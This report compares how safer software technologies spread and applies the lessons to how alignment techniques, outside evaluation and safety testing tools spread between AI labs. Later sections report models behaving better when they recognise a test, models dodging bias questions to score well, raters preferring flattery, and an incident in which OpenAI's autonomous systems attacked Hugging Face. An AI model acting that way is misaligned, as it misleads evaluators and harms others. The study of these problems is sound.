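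Exemptions make mandates affordable, but they can leave out the systems that most need attention. The NSA allows shorter, 2,048-bit RSA keys in some cases to support old equipment. It also warns that some devices may never be able to change the algorithm that checks their built-in software, so owners would have to replace the hardware. An exemption for such devices saves money now but may keep them in use for decades. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting an end date for each exemption and publishing a list of the exemptions.

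A mandate can also lock in a standard too early. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards for key agreement and digital signatures. According to Otto, the company said it had found no practical attack but was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. The attacks it did find would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026). Valsorda found the result mildly reassuring because it suggested that AI labs had examined the standards closely and found nothing worse.

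But the standards are young, and Schneier was at first surprised that the NSA would respond to better AI mathematics by recommending less-studied algorithms. One precaution is a *hybrid*, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had opposed hybrids, but in December it accepted a common one that pairs ML-KEM with Curve25519, apparently because browsers and servers already supported it. If Valsorda is right about the curves, that hybrid's safety now depends mainly on ML-KEM.

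Rule-makers can require a result instead of naming a method, as the EU did with secure defaults. Such a rule goes out of date more slowly but is harder to check, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a default is secure. Rule-makers can also require that owners be able to replace whatever method they use. The NSA and Britain's NCSC, in the latter's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), now treat this ability as part of the migration. It costs more at the start because devices need spare memory and processing power for algorithms that nobody has chosen yet.

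Small developers have the best grounds for complaint about a mandate. In the example of the research team, each person who downloaded its models gained $10 from the switch, so a mandate does more good than harm only if more than 80 people download them. For a team with 20 downloaders, a forced conversion would cost $1,200 and bring total benefits of $600. A rule that treats every publisher alike would force many conversions that cost more than they are worth.

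Fixed penalties are harder on small companies. The maximum fine under the Cyber Resilience Act is €15 million or 2.5% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so any company with turnover below €600 million faces the same €15 million maximum. For a company with turnover of €3 million, that is five years of sales. Authorities must take a company's size into account, so a fine that large is unlikely, but a cautious owner may still pay for legal advice or stop selling in Europe. A better rule for model files would start with hubs and widely used libraries, where one change protects many people.

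### Deadlines set before a cheap path exists

The 2015 HTTPS order came six months before Let's Encrypt opened to the public. Certificates were still expensive and tedious to install when agencies received their deadline, but a free, automated service was available for the last 12 months before it. That probably made the deadline more realistic, though many federal sites were large enough to afford commercial certificates anyway.

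DNSSEC is a reason not to rely too heavily on tools, since agencies had guidance and a pilot before their deadline and some still missed it by more than a decade. Their delay did little visible harm to anyone outside those agencies. Making a switch easier seems to help most when not switching also has drawbacks.

In early 2025 there was no cheap, reliable way to replace large amounts of old C and C++ with memory-safe code, so a binding deadline would have forced companies to choose between rushing rewrites and breaking the rule. Asking companies for plans was more realistic, but it gave them little reason to carry the plans out.

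An early deadline can still be useful if it applies to people who can build the migration path. Hurst argues that a public warning from the NSA gives suppliers a reason to prioritize post-quantum work, because they all learn at the same time what buyers will ask for. A small site owner, however, has to wait for someone else to create a new kind of certificate. Google's plan for March 2027 sets a date for owners to leave P-256 authorities, which they can do now, but doesn't set one for adopting post-quantum certificates they can't yet get.

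Companies that can build the migration path have also set their own deadlines. Cloudflare (2026) moved its target for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027 and aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March. If it then installs them for its customers, as hosting companies did with Let's Encrypt, many site owners will be able to switch before anyone requires them to.

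## Comparing the cases: what predicts the speed of adoption

Comparing the four migrations with each other, and with some that went worse, helps show which of the eight predictors of speed are reliable.

### The four migrations side by side

| | Pickle to safetensors | HTTP to HTTPS | C and C++ to memory-safe languages | AngularJS to React |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available from | September 2022 | 1994 | 2015 (Rust) | 2013 |
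| Half of new use | Within 4 years, exact date missing | Missing | 10 years for Android's low-level code, missing elsewhere | Missing |
| Nine tenths of new use | Within 4 years | Missing | Not reached at Android by 2025 | Missing |
| Half of all use | Within 2.5 years | About 22 years | Not reached at Android by 2024 | Missing |
| Nine tenths of all use | Not reached after 2.5 years | About 25 years | Not reached at Android by 2024 | Missing |
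| Migration cost | Little work to convert a model, more to test it | About $300 a year for a small site, later almost nothing | Training for new code, perhaps $1,000 a line to rewrite old code | A rewrite, often spread over years |
| Private benefit beyond safety | Faster loading | New browser features, slightly better search ranking | Faster code reviews, fewer changes undone | Popularity, ease of learning, continued support |
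| Who controlled the default | Hugging Face and PyTorch | Browser makers and hosting companies | Owners of each code base | Each team |
| Strongest mandate | None found | Browser restrictions and warnings | Voluntary US request for plans | End of support, with no penalty |

The safetensors figures count popular repositories without a pickle file, some of which may use a format other than safetensors. The HTTPS figures count page loads rather than sites. The React column is mostly empty because surveys have counted who uses each framework, not what share of new projects chose it each year.

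The choice of starting date can reverse the ranking. HTTPS looks very slow if the count begins in 1994, but counting from December 2015, when certificates became free and automatic, it took about a year to reach half of page loads and about four to reach nine tenths. That pace is similar to that of safetensors among new models, although HTTPS had a large head start by then.

### Three harder cases

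All four migrations made real progress somewhere, so none of them is an example of failure. The migrations to IPv6, DNSSEC and Python 3 were more difficult.

IPv4, the older system of internet addresses, has enough addresses for only a few billion devices. Engineers published its successor, IPv6, in December 1995, mainly to provide more addresses rather than to improve safety. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) gives a worldwide figure of 42%, probably lower because APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, weights each country by its number of internet users.

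*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017; RFC 8170) explains why IPv6 spread slowly. It is a review for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical direction. Internet providers and websites gained almost nothing by adding IPv6 while everyone could still reach them over IPv4. Engineers also found ways for many devices to share one address, which made the shortage of IPv4 addresses less urgent. Adoption rose significantly only some years after regional registries had run out of them.

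DNSSEC, the system of signed internet addresses that US agencies were slow to adopt, has done worse. In 2025, after 20 years, only about 7% of domains had working signatures, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). Domain owners often have to copy settings from one company to another by hand, and a mistake can make their site unreachable. Several national registries, including those of Switzerland and Sweden, have automated this process. The registry for .com, which has 42% of all domains, can't do so without approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names.

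Python 3 came out in December 2008 and couldn't run most existing Python programs without changes. JetBrains' *The State of Developer Ecosystem Survey in 2018* (2018) found that 75% of Python developers mainly used version 3, up from 53% in the previous survey. Sargent's *Report* cites a separate JetBrains survey in which Python 2's share was 25% in 2017, 16% in 2018 and 10% in 2019. Their 2017 figures differ, but Python 3 seems to have taken at most nine years to reach half of Python developers and about 11 to reach nine tenths.

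### What internet engineers learned from earlier protocols

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008; RFC 5218), an earlier review for the same board, examined eight cases and concluded that a new protocol mainly has to meet a real need and benefit early adopters before the rest of the internet supports it. Good design and security mattered little at first. For example, WEP, an early encryption method for wireless networks, spread widely despite serious flaws because each network's owner could turn it on independently and there was no alternative. The review advises waiting five to ten years before judging a protocol a failure, so it is too early to give up on Rust in Linux.

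Eight hand-picked cases can't show how often these patterns hold, but larger studies partly support them. Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin (2015), in *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?*, found that among new protocols for applications and for carrying their data, security extensions were the most likely to fail. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, analysed 155 internet standards that experts had labelled as widely deployed or not. Standards that might require changes across the whole internet had about a third of the odds of success, while those that required changes only at the two ends of a connection did better. Security made no clear difference in that analysis.

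### Which predictors hold up

The best-supported prediction is that a migration goes faster when a few organisations can act for many users. DNSSEC is a useful comparison because it depends on two groups. Domain owners have to sign their names, and resolvers, the services that look up addresses for users, have to check the signatures. In 2025, resolvers checked signatures for about 36% of users, but only 7% of domains had working signatures. CircleID points out that the 36% largely reflects which resolver each internet provider has chosen, while the 7% reflects decisions by individual owners.

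A default that breaks nothing also seems to work well. ECN, a standard from 2001, lets network equipment signal congestion without discarding data. Early attempts to use it crashed some home routers, and firewalls began blocking it. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers started accepting ECN by default, but only when the other computer requested it. Thaler reports that support among the million most popular web servers rose from almost zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. Use was much lower because most visitors' computers weren't yet requesting ECN.

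ECN also counts against the prediction that fast adoption needs either a noticeable gain or outside pressure, since server owners had neither. The prediction still seems to hold when adopters have to decide for themselves. By early 2023, about 60% of Dutch .nl domains had DNSSEC, which CircleID (2023) attributes partly to financial incentives. *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (APNIC, 2023) puts the share in .com at 4.3%. The technology was the same, so local incentives probably explain much of the gap.

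Reducing the work of switching speeds adoption, but a converter has to do nearly all of that work. Hugging Face's converter produced almost every safetensors copy in older repositories, yet owners ignored most of its proposals. *Porting the LSST Data Management Pipeline Software to Python 3* (2016) describes how developers for a large telescope used automatic tools for a first pass at converting their code. They had started only in 2016 and hoped to finish in early 2018, according to Jenness (2017) in *Modern Python at the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope*.

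Adopters could switch one piece at a time in all four migrations, so comparing them can't properly test whether doing so helps. Thaler warns that during a long overlap between the old and new systems, people may keep adding to the old one, and attackers can target whichever is weaker.

Where early adopters gain little, adoption tends to stay low for years, and the expected steep climb may not follow. *Google Stats Now Showing Over 8% IPv6* (York, 2015) put IPv6's share at over 8% in September 2015. Since then it has risen by an average of only about four percentage points a year.

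Thaler and Aboba agree that adoption is easiest when the people who have to make the change also benefit from it. The four migrations neither confirm nor refute this. Safetensors mostly protects people who download models, but publishers adopted it for new models, probably because it also saved them time.

The evidence on deadlines is mixed. Popular sites switched to HTTPS in greater numbers in the year that browser warnings began, but developers did not rush to leave Python 2 before its support ended on 1 January 2020. The share of developers using it fell by more than a third in each of the two years before that date. JetBrains put the share at 5% in 2021, which implies a slightly slower fall afterwards. Important libraries had stopped adding features for Python 2 before support ended, so developers felt some of the consequences early. Governments had little success promoting IPv6 through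 tax incentives in Japan and South Korea or mandates in Belgium and Singapore. Thaler concludes that few of these measures were valuable enough to make much difference.

Quick turnover clearly helped safer model files spread, though mostly because replacing old files automatically raises the share of new ones. The evidence from Python is weaker. JetBrains suggested that Python 2 lingered in web development in 2019 because web developers had more old code than people in newer fields. But by 2021, the remaining Python 2 users were more likely to do data analysis than web development.

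### Do incidents move people?

People often say that nothing changes until something goes badly wrong. The dates give that belief only limited support.

In July 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky revealed a practical way to forge the answers that direct people to websites. DNSSEC is meant to prevent this kind of forgery. The following month the US government ordered its agencies to adopt it, yet most domain owners still hadn't done so 17 years later. Software makers had quickly released an update that made the forgery harder, which probably removed much of the urgency.

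Edward Snowden's disclosure of mass surveillance in June 2013 is the obvious incident that might have sped up HTTPS adoption. But most page loads in Chrome still used HTTP in 2015, and long-lived popular sites switched fastest in 2017. The disclosures may have helped less directly, by persuading browser makers and large companies to act. The Heartbleed flaw of April 2014 was a memory error, but Android didn't begin moving to memory-safe languages until around 2019.

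Casey and colleagues found that 131 conversions from pickle to safetensors took place on 27 March 2024, nearly a third of all the safetensors additions in the older repositories they studied. HiddenLayer had published its attack on the safetensors converter five weeks earlier. The researchers guessed that a new, more secure version of the converter caused the jump, but they found no firm evidence. So many conversions in one day seem more likely to have come from one organisation converting its models than from many owners alarmed by the attack.

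People responded quickly to the React flaw in 2025, but most needed only a small update. Google also announced Chrome's deadline for P-256 keys the day after the NSA's warning. Incidents seem to speed up small repairs and decisions by powerful organisations more than changes that require a lot of work from many separate owners.

### What the comparison can't separate

Several measures usually arrived together, as they did for HTTPS, so the comparison can't give each its own share of the credit.

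Researchers also measure popular technologies more. They can count public models on Hugging Face and page loads in Chrome, but they know much less about private models and company applications. Slow migrations may be more common there, where owners have old software and no outsiders are monitoring it.

Attackers also target some of these technologies more than others. They were exploiting memory errors long before anyone shared AI models, and malicious pickle files still seem rare. If attacks on model files had been common in 2022, publishers might have deleted their pickle files much sooner.

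### A simple scoring rule

The evidence suggests a rough score out of six for a proposed migration:

- 1 point if adopters soon notice a gain other than safety
- 1 point if the first adopter benefits without waiting for others
- 2 points if a few organisations can switch most users without breaking what already works
- 1 point if switching one file, site or component takes less than a day
- 1 point if someone attaches a prompt consequence to staying put

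A score of 5 or 6 suggests that the safer technology will reach 90% of new use within about five years. A score of 3 or 4 suggests that it will reach half within about ten years. With a score of 2 or less, adoption will probably still be below half after ten years unless conditions change.

| | Noticeable gain | First adopter benefits | Few act for many | Under a day | Consequence | Total | What happened |
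|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS before 2015 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Below half after 20 years |
| HTTPS from 2017 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Above nine tenths by about 2020 |
| Safetensors for new models | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Nine tenths within 4 years |
| Rust at Android | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Half of new low-level code in about 6 years |
| ECN on servers from 2008 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 65% support after about 6 years |
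| Rust in Linux | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.39% of code after almost 4 years |

The move from AngularJS to React can't be used to test the rule because its speed is unknown, but IPv6 is a reasonable check. An established internet provider scores 2 because it can switch on IPv6 for all its customers but must spend heavily and gains little until others adopt it. The rule therefore predicts a share below half after ten years, and the actual share was about 8% after almost 20.

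A new mobile network scores 4 because it can save money from the start by building around IPv6. APNIC gives the example of Reliance Jio in India, where Ford puts adoption at 72%. Ford also reports 73% in France and 10% in Spain. Both countries have long-established providers that would get much the same score, so the rule doesn't explain the difference. It also underrates Python 3, which scores no more than 2 but reached half of developers within nine years.

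The rule deserves little trust as a forecast, because its points and thresholds come from cases whose outcomes were already known. McQuistin and colleagues tested a similar idea more rigorously. Their basic model used traits such as a standard's scope, its effect on performance and whether its value depended on other adopters. Given one widely deployed standard and one that wasn't, the model ranked the deployed one higher about 65% of the time, while guessing would do so 50% of the time. Adding information about authors, emails and the text raised this to 84%. But the study started with 177 possible traits and only 155 standards, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

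A one-point difference between two migrations therefore means very little. The score is more useful for finding what to change, since a low score can rise, as it did for HTTPS, which went from 1 to 6 in a few years.

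## How alignment techniques have spread between AI labs

A handful of companies, usually called labs, train the most capable AI models. Each decides for itself how to make its models behave, but many have adopted the same *alignment techniques*, which are training or testing methods meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. The best evidence that a lab uses a technique is its own statement that it does. A model's behaviour is much weaker evidence, because different kinds of training can produce similar behaviour.

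| Practice | First published by | Next lab to document its use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training language models on human feedback | OpenAI, September 2019 | DeepMind, March 2022 | 30 months |
| A public document on how models should behave | Anthropic, May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | 12 months |
| Inspect, a testing tool | UK AI Security Institute, May 2024 | Anthropic, October 2025 | At most 17 months |
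| Petri, a testing tool | Anthropic, October 2025 | No rival lab found | Unknown |
| Staff-like access for outside evaluators | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026, with tighter limits | 32 days |

These lags run from one publication to the next, so a lab may have started using a technique months before the date shown.

### Training on human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't teach it to answer questions helpfully or turn down dangerous requests. Developers can teach it these things with people's judgements, usually in three steps:

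1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. People compare several of the model's answers to the same request. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. Developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty if it drifts too far from where it started.

The reward model turns two scores into a prediction about which answer people will prefer. If answers A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, then

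probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to give a machine a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train programs that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some new behaviours. The researchers came from OpenAI and DeepMind, so two labs had the method from the start.

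OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models in 2019, but the result that mattered commercially came in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI's researchers used RLHF on GPT-3, the company's main language model, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, though OpenAI also had to pay people to judge answers. Scores fell on some standard tests, an example of an *alignment tax*, meaning capability, money or time lost to an alignment technique. The researchers recovered most of that loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

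OpenAI had already made these models the default for its business customers in January 2022. Other developers soon described similar training in their own papers:

- DeepMind in March 2022, for a research model that quoted sources
- Anthropic in April 2022, for a general assistant
- Meta in July 2023, for Llama 2
- Alibaba in September 2023, for Qwen
- Google in December 2023, for Gemini
- DeepSeek in January 2024, with a simpler method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model

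The method took two years to spread, counting from when OpenAI put it into a product, or six and a half counting from the Atari experiments. The later starting date is fairer, as it is with HTTPS, because a working version was available by then.

The method probably reached its first adopters through published papers and researchers who changed employers. Two of the 2017 researchers, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic, and the InstructGPT paper notes that one of its authors had since moved there. Competition probably mattered more later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success showed competitors that people wanted a model trained this way. Meta, Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek all documented using the method after that, but they were also releasing more chat models by then, so the timing alone can't prove that ChatGPT persuaded them.

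Like React's automatic escaping, human feedback spread as part of a product people wanted, but its safety benefit was less certain. React escapes text the same way for everyone, whereas training on human feedback teaches a model to give the answers its raters prefer. Each lab writes its own instructions for raters, and Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. A lab can therefore adopt the technique fully and make its model more popular without making it much safer.

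It has also become harder to tell how labs use people's judgements. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI developers on openness, gave OpenAI 0 in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* for disclosing how it acquired training data. OpenAI had said only that its o3 and o4-mini models learned partly from information provided by users and "human trainers and researchers". The centre's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave a 1 to Anthropic, which had mentioned data-labelling services and paid contractors. Readers can infer from these statements that people still shape the models, but not how they do so.

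### Written behaviour documents

In December 2022 Anthropic described a way to replace some human judgements with a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. A model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and an AI model then compares answers in place of people. Anthropic published the constitution for its Claude models in May 2023, and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind the rules.

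OpenAI published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in May 2024. It said it intended to give the document to researchers and the people who judge answers, and was still exploring whether models could learn from it directly. In December 2024, two years after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI described using a similar technique, training its reasoning models on the text of its safety rules.

The claim that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic is only an inference. OpenAI had published part of its instructions for human reviewers in February 2023, before Claude's constitution came out, and DeepMind had trained a research model on a list of written rules in 2022. Several labs may each have found that people judging answers need consistent instructions. By 2024 Google had also published guidelines for its Gemini app, though they mainly listed kinds of output to avoid.

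These documents have some commercial value, because business customers want to know how a model will behave and AI judgements cost less than human ones. They are also easy to copy, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both given up copyright in theirs, so another developer could adopt one in an afternoon. Training a model to follow the document is the expensive part, and labs publish much less about it.

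### Shared tools for testing behaviour

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect as free software in May 2024. Inspect handles the routine parts of a test, such as sending questions to a model and recording the answers, so researchers don't have to write that code themselves. Anthropic built Petri to run on top of Inspect.

Anthropic designed Petri to test a model through long simulated conversations. A researcher describes a situation, and one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and imitates any tools the tested model tries to use. Another AI model, the judge, then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. A researcher can try out an idea in minutes, so users notice the tool's benefit immediately.

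Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute had adopted it by January 2026, about three months after its release, and has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. There is less evidence that rival labs have adopted it. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions a collaboration with OpenAI, but in that exercise each company ran its own tests on the other's models. Anthropic's use of Petri on OpenAI's models doesn't show that OpenAI adopted it.

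A lab may hesitate to judge its models with a competitor's tool. In May 2026, Anthropic gave its AI test tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit that also works on Inspect (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic did this after seven months, whereas Hugging Face took three and a half years to make a similar move with safetensors. Anyone can now run Petri without depending on Anthropic, though a shared tool cannot make a lab act on the results.

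### Outside evaluators with staff-like access

For years, outside groups have tested some models before release. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, lists its assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that US and UK government institutes and three independent organisations had tested early versions and final candidates of o3.

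The testing group Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the lab's staff may have been using the model for months, and it could have caused harm inside the company. Many risks also depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can check those procedures by testing the model alone.

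Labs had begun giving outside evaluators more access before any lab offered them access similar to its own staff's. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

In September 2026, after an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his pledge as a response to Anthropic's. Rivalry therefore spread the commitment from Anthropic to OpenAI within days. Both companies had also made commitments on outside evaluation in an agreement with the White House.

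Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members got company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies.

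OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a narrow job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR would examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and the company Goodfire would analyse what happens inside models as they train. The research group Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

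The label of employee-like access spread faster than the access itself. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, that no standards existed yet for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. By December, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce also said its access wasn't employee-like.

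Anthropic's arrangement with METR also has limits. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected that METR has close social ties to AI companies and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

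Even so, both companies let outsiders see more than they had a year earlier, and Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's pilot partly because it was voluntary. The episode also matches the software cases, where incidents sped up decisions by powerful organisations more than they sped up changes by many separate owners.

### Whether anything spreads as fast without a product benefit

Training on human feedback reached most leading developers within two years. No technique that only makes models safer appears to have spread that fast. The scoring rule from the software cases gives human feedback about 4 points out of 6, because users noticed the improvement, the first adopter benefited even if no one else adopted it, and a few labs could make the switch for everyone. That score predicts only that human feedback would reach half of new use within about ten years, so the rule seems to underestimate how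 quickly rivals copy something that improves a product.

Outside testing is a useful comparison because it does little to improve the product. METR worked with OpenAI and Anthropic in March 2023, but Google and Meta took part in its joint exercise only in February 2026. Other groups had already tested Google's models by then. The practice of giving outside testers staff-like access spread much faster, at least in name, but OpenAI's version left out much of what made that access useful.

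Some purely protective techniques may have spread unnoticed outside the labs, since a lab has little reason to announce that it copied a competitor's training method. Others are too new to judge, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data and inoculation prompting, which asks the model for a bad behaviour during training so that it is less likely to show that behaviour elsewhere.

### How labs differ from software users

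Old models fall out of use much faster than old software. METR's list includes GPT-5 in August 2025, a successor that November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Suppose 90% of use moves to newer models each year and every new model has a certain protection. Unprotected models would then account for 10% of use after one year and 1% after two, without anyone having to update the old ones.

But replacing models quickly also means that labs have to adopt a technique again for each one. A website that has moved to HTTPS usually stays there, whereas a lab can drop a training step from its next model without telling anyone. If a lab releases four models a year and has a 90% chance of keeping the technique each time, the chance that it still uses the technique after two years is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

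Persuasion is easier with so few adopters, because someone promoting a technique may need to convince only half a dozen companies. Their leaders watch each other closely and can make public commitments, as Amodei and Altman did. A technique that is worth using only if rivals use it too should also be easier to get started than DNSSEC was. However, each refusal matters more. If one lab's model could cause a disaster that affects everyone, the public is still exposed to that risk when five labs out of six adopt the technique.

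Secrecy mostly slows the spread of alignment techniques between labs. Anthropic treats details of its training as commercially sensitive, and some of them could help malicious users. Labs probably have the most reason to hide techniques that also improve their products, since competitors would copy those fastest. OpenAI and DeepMind published human feedback training in 2017, before either sold a chatbot. A lab that discovered an equally valuable technique today might keep it secret, and it would then spread mainly when employees changed jobs.

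Each leading lab also has to be persuaded separately, because the labs have no equivalent of PyTorch's `torch.load`, where one upstream change reached most users. They may use PyTorch, but each writes its own training process and sets the defaults in it. On the other hand, nobody upstream can break a lab's process by changing a default, so labs have less reason to add an opt-out like the one flair's maintainers added.

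The most serious difference may be that labs can't easily tell whether an alignment technique worked. A safetensors file contains no executable code, whatever model it holds. Alignment techniques have no such guarantee, and one that works on today's model may fail on a more capable one. Test results can also mislead, as when Anthropic found that some of its models had scored as free of bias only because they weren't answering the questions.

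Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in normal use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes attempts to make simulated conversations more realistic by rewriting the situations and having another model reject implausible messages. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test by a median of 47%. Several models also took less unprompted action in the more realistic versions. *Petri 2.0* says this was probably because they overlooked opportunities to misbehave that were now better hidden. A lab could therefore mistake a change in the test for an improvement in the model.

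Weak measurement slows adoption because labs that sincerely want to use a technique can't show that it is worthwhile. It also makes it easier for others to get credit for a token effort. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in October 2026 that inconsistent measurement methods also make results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. The software around a model affects results too, since good tools can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

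### Chinese and open-weight developers

Alibaba and DeepSeek adopted training on comparisons between answers within about two years of OpenAI's first product to use it. They learned the method from published papers and, like other developers, had a commercial reason to want a more helpful model. Open code also helped smaller developers. Hugging Face's free TRL library includes ready-made versions of the main methods, so a safer default in TRL could reach many developers who would never write their own training code.

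When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and test the model without the developer's involvement. METR assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models this way in 2025. But outside testers see only the finished model and can't check how the developer trained it or used it internally.

Downstream users can also remove safeguards from open-weight models, so a technique the original developer adopted may not protect people who interact with an altered copy.

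These developers matter when a technique spreads only among the leading American labs. In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that is about right, people could soon get a similarly capable model from a developer that hadn't adopted the technique.

### What the law requires

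The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both impose duties on developers of the most capable models. Neither requires a particular alignment technique.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
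| Start date | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Assessment | Test models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce serious risks | Assess catastrophic risks as set out in the developer's own safety framework |
| Disclosure | Keep documents for regulators and report serious incidents | Publish the framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
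| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU law requires developers to reduce risks but lets them choose how. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter lists possible measures, including filtering training data and training a model to refuse some requests, but doesn't require any particular one. Signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified, but they don't have to give those evaluators staff-like access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer, though the law applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU.

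SB 53 relies on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. With each new model, it must also summarise its assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require it to use any.

California's AI safety law can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken the law when it released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI hadn't published the risk assessments it had committed to, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

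If a lab wrote an alignment technique into its framework, California could enforce that commitment, at least until the lab published a revised framework explaining the change. This gives cautious labs a reason to promise less. The fine for one violation is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and a smaller share for the largest labs, so bad publicity may worry them more.

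Governments could also pay for outside evaluators or guarantee their access, which would partly answer Gyges's objection that a lab can withdraw that access. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims to propose how this might work by 15 December 2026.

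## Planning the spread of an alignment technique

Neither the EU nor California requires a particular alignment technique, so anyone who wants labs to use one has to persuade them. The software migrations suggest the order below, in which a requirement comes only after switching has become easy.

| Step | What to do | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name who must act | List the people who can change a lab's training process or a shared library | Everyone agrees with the idea, but none of them can approve the change |
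| 2. Measure present use | Record which new models use the technique, which don't, and which are unknown | The figure changes a lot when someone else counts |
| 3. Price the switch | Add up labour, computing, testing and lost capability, then check the total in one trial | The trial costs several times the estimate, or a lab keeps promising the technique for its next model |
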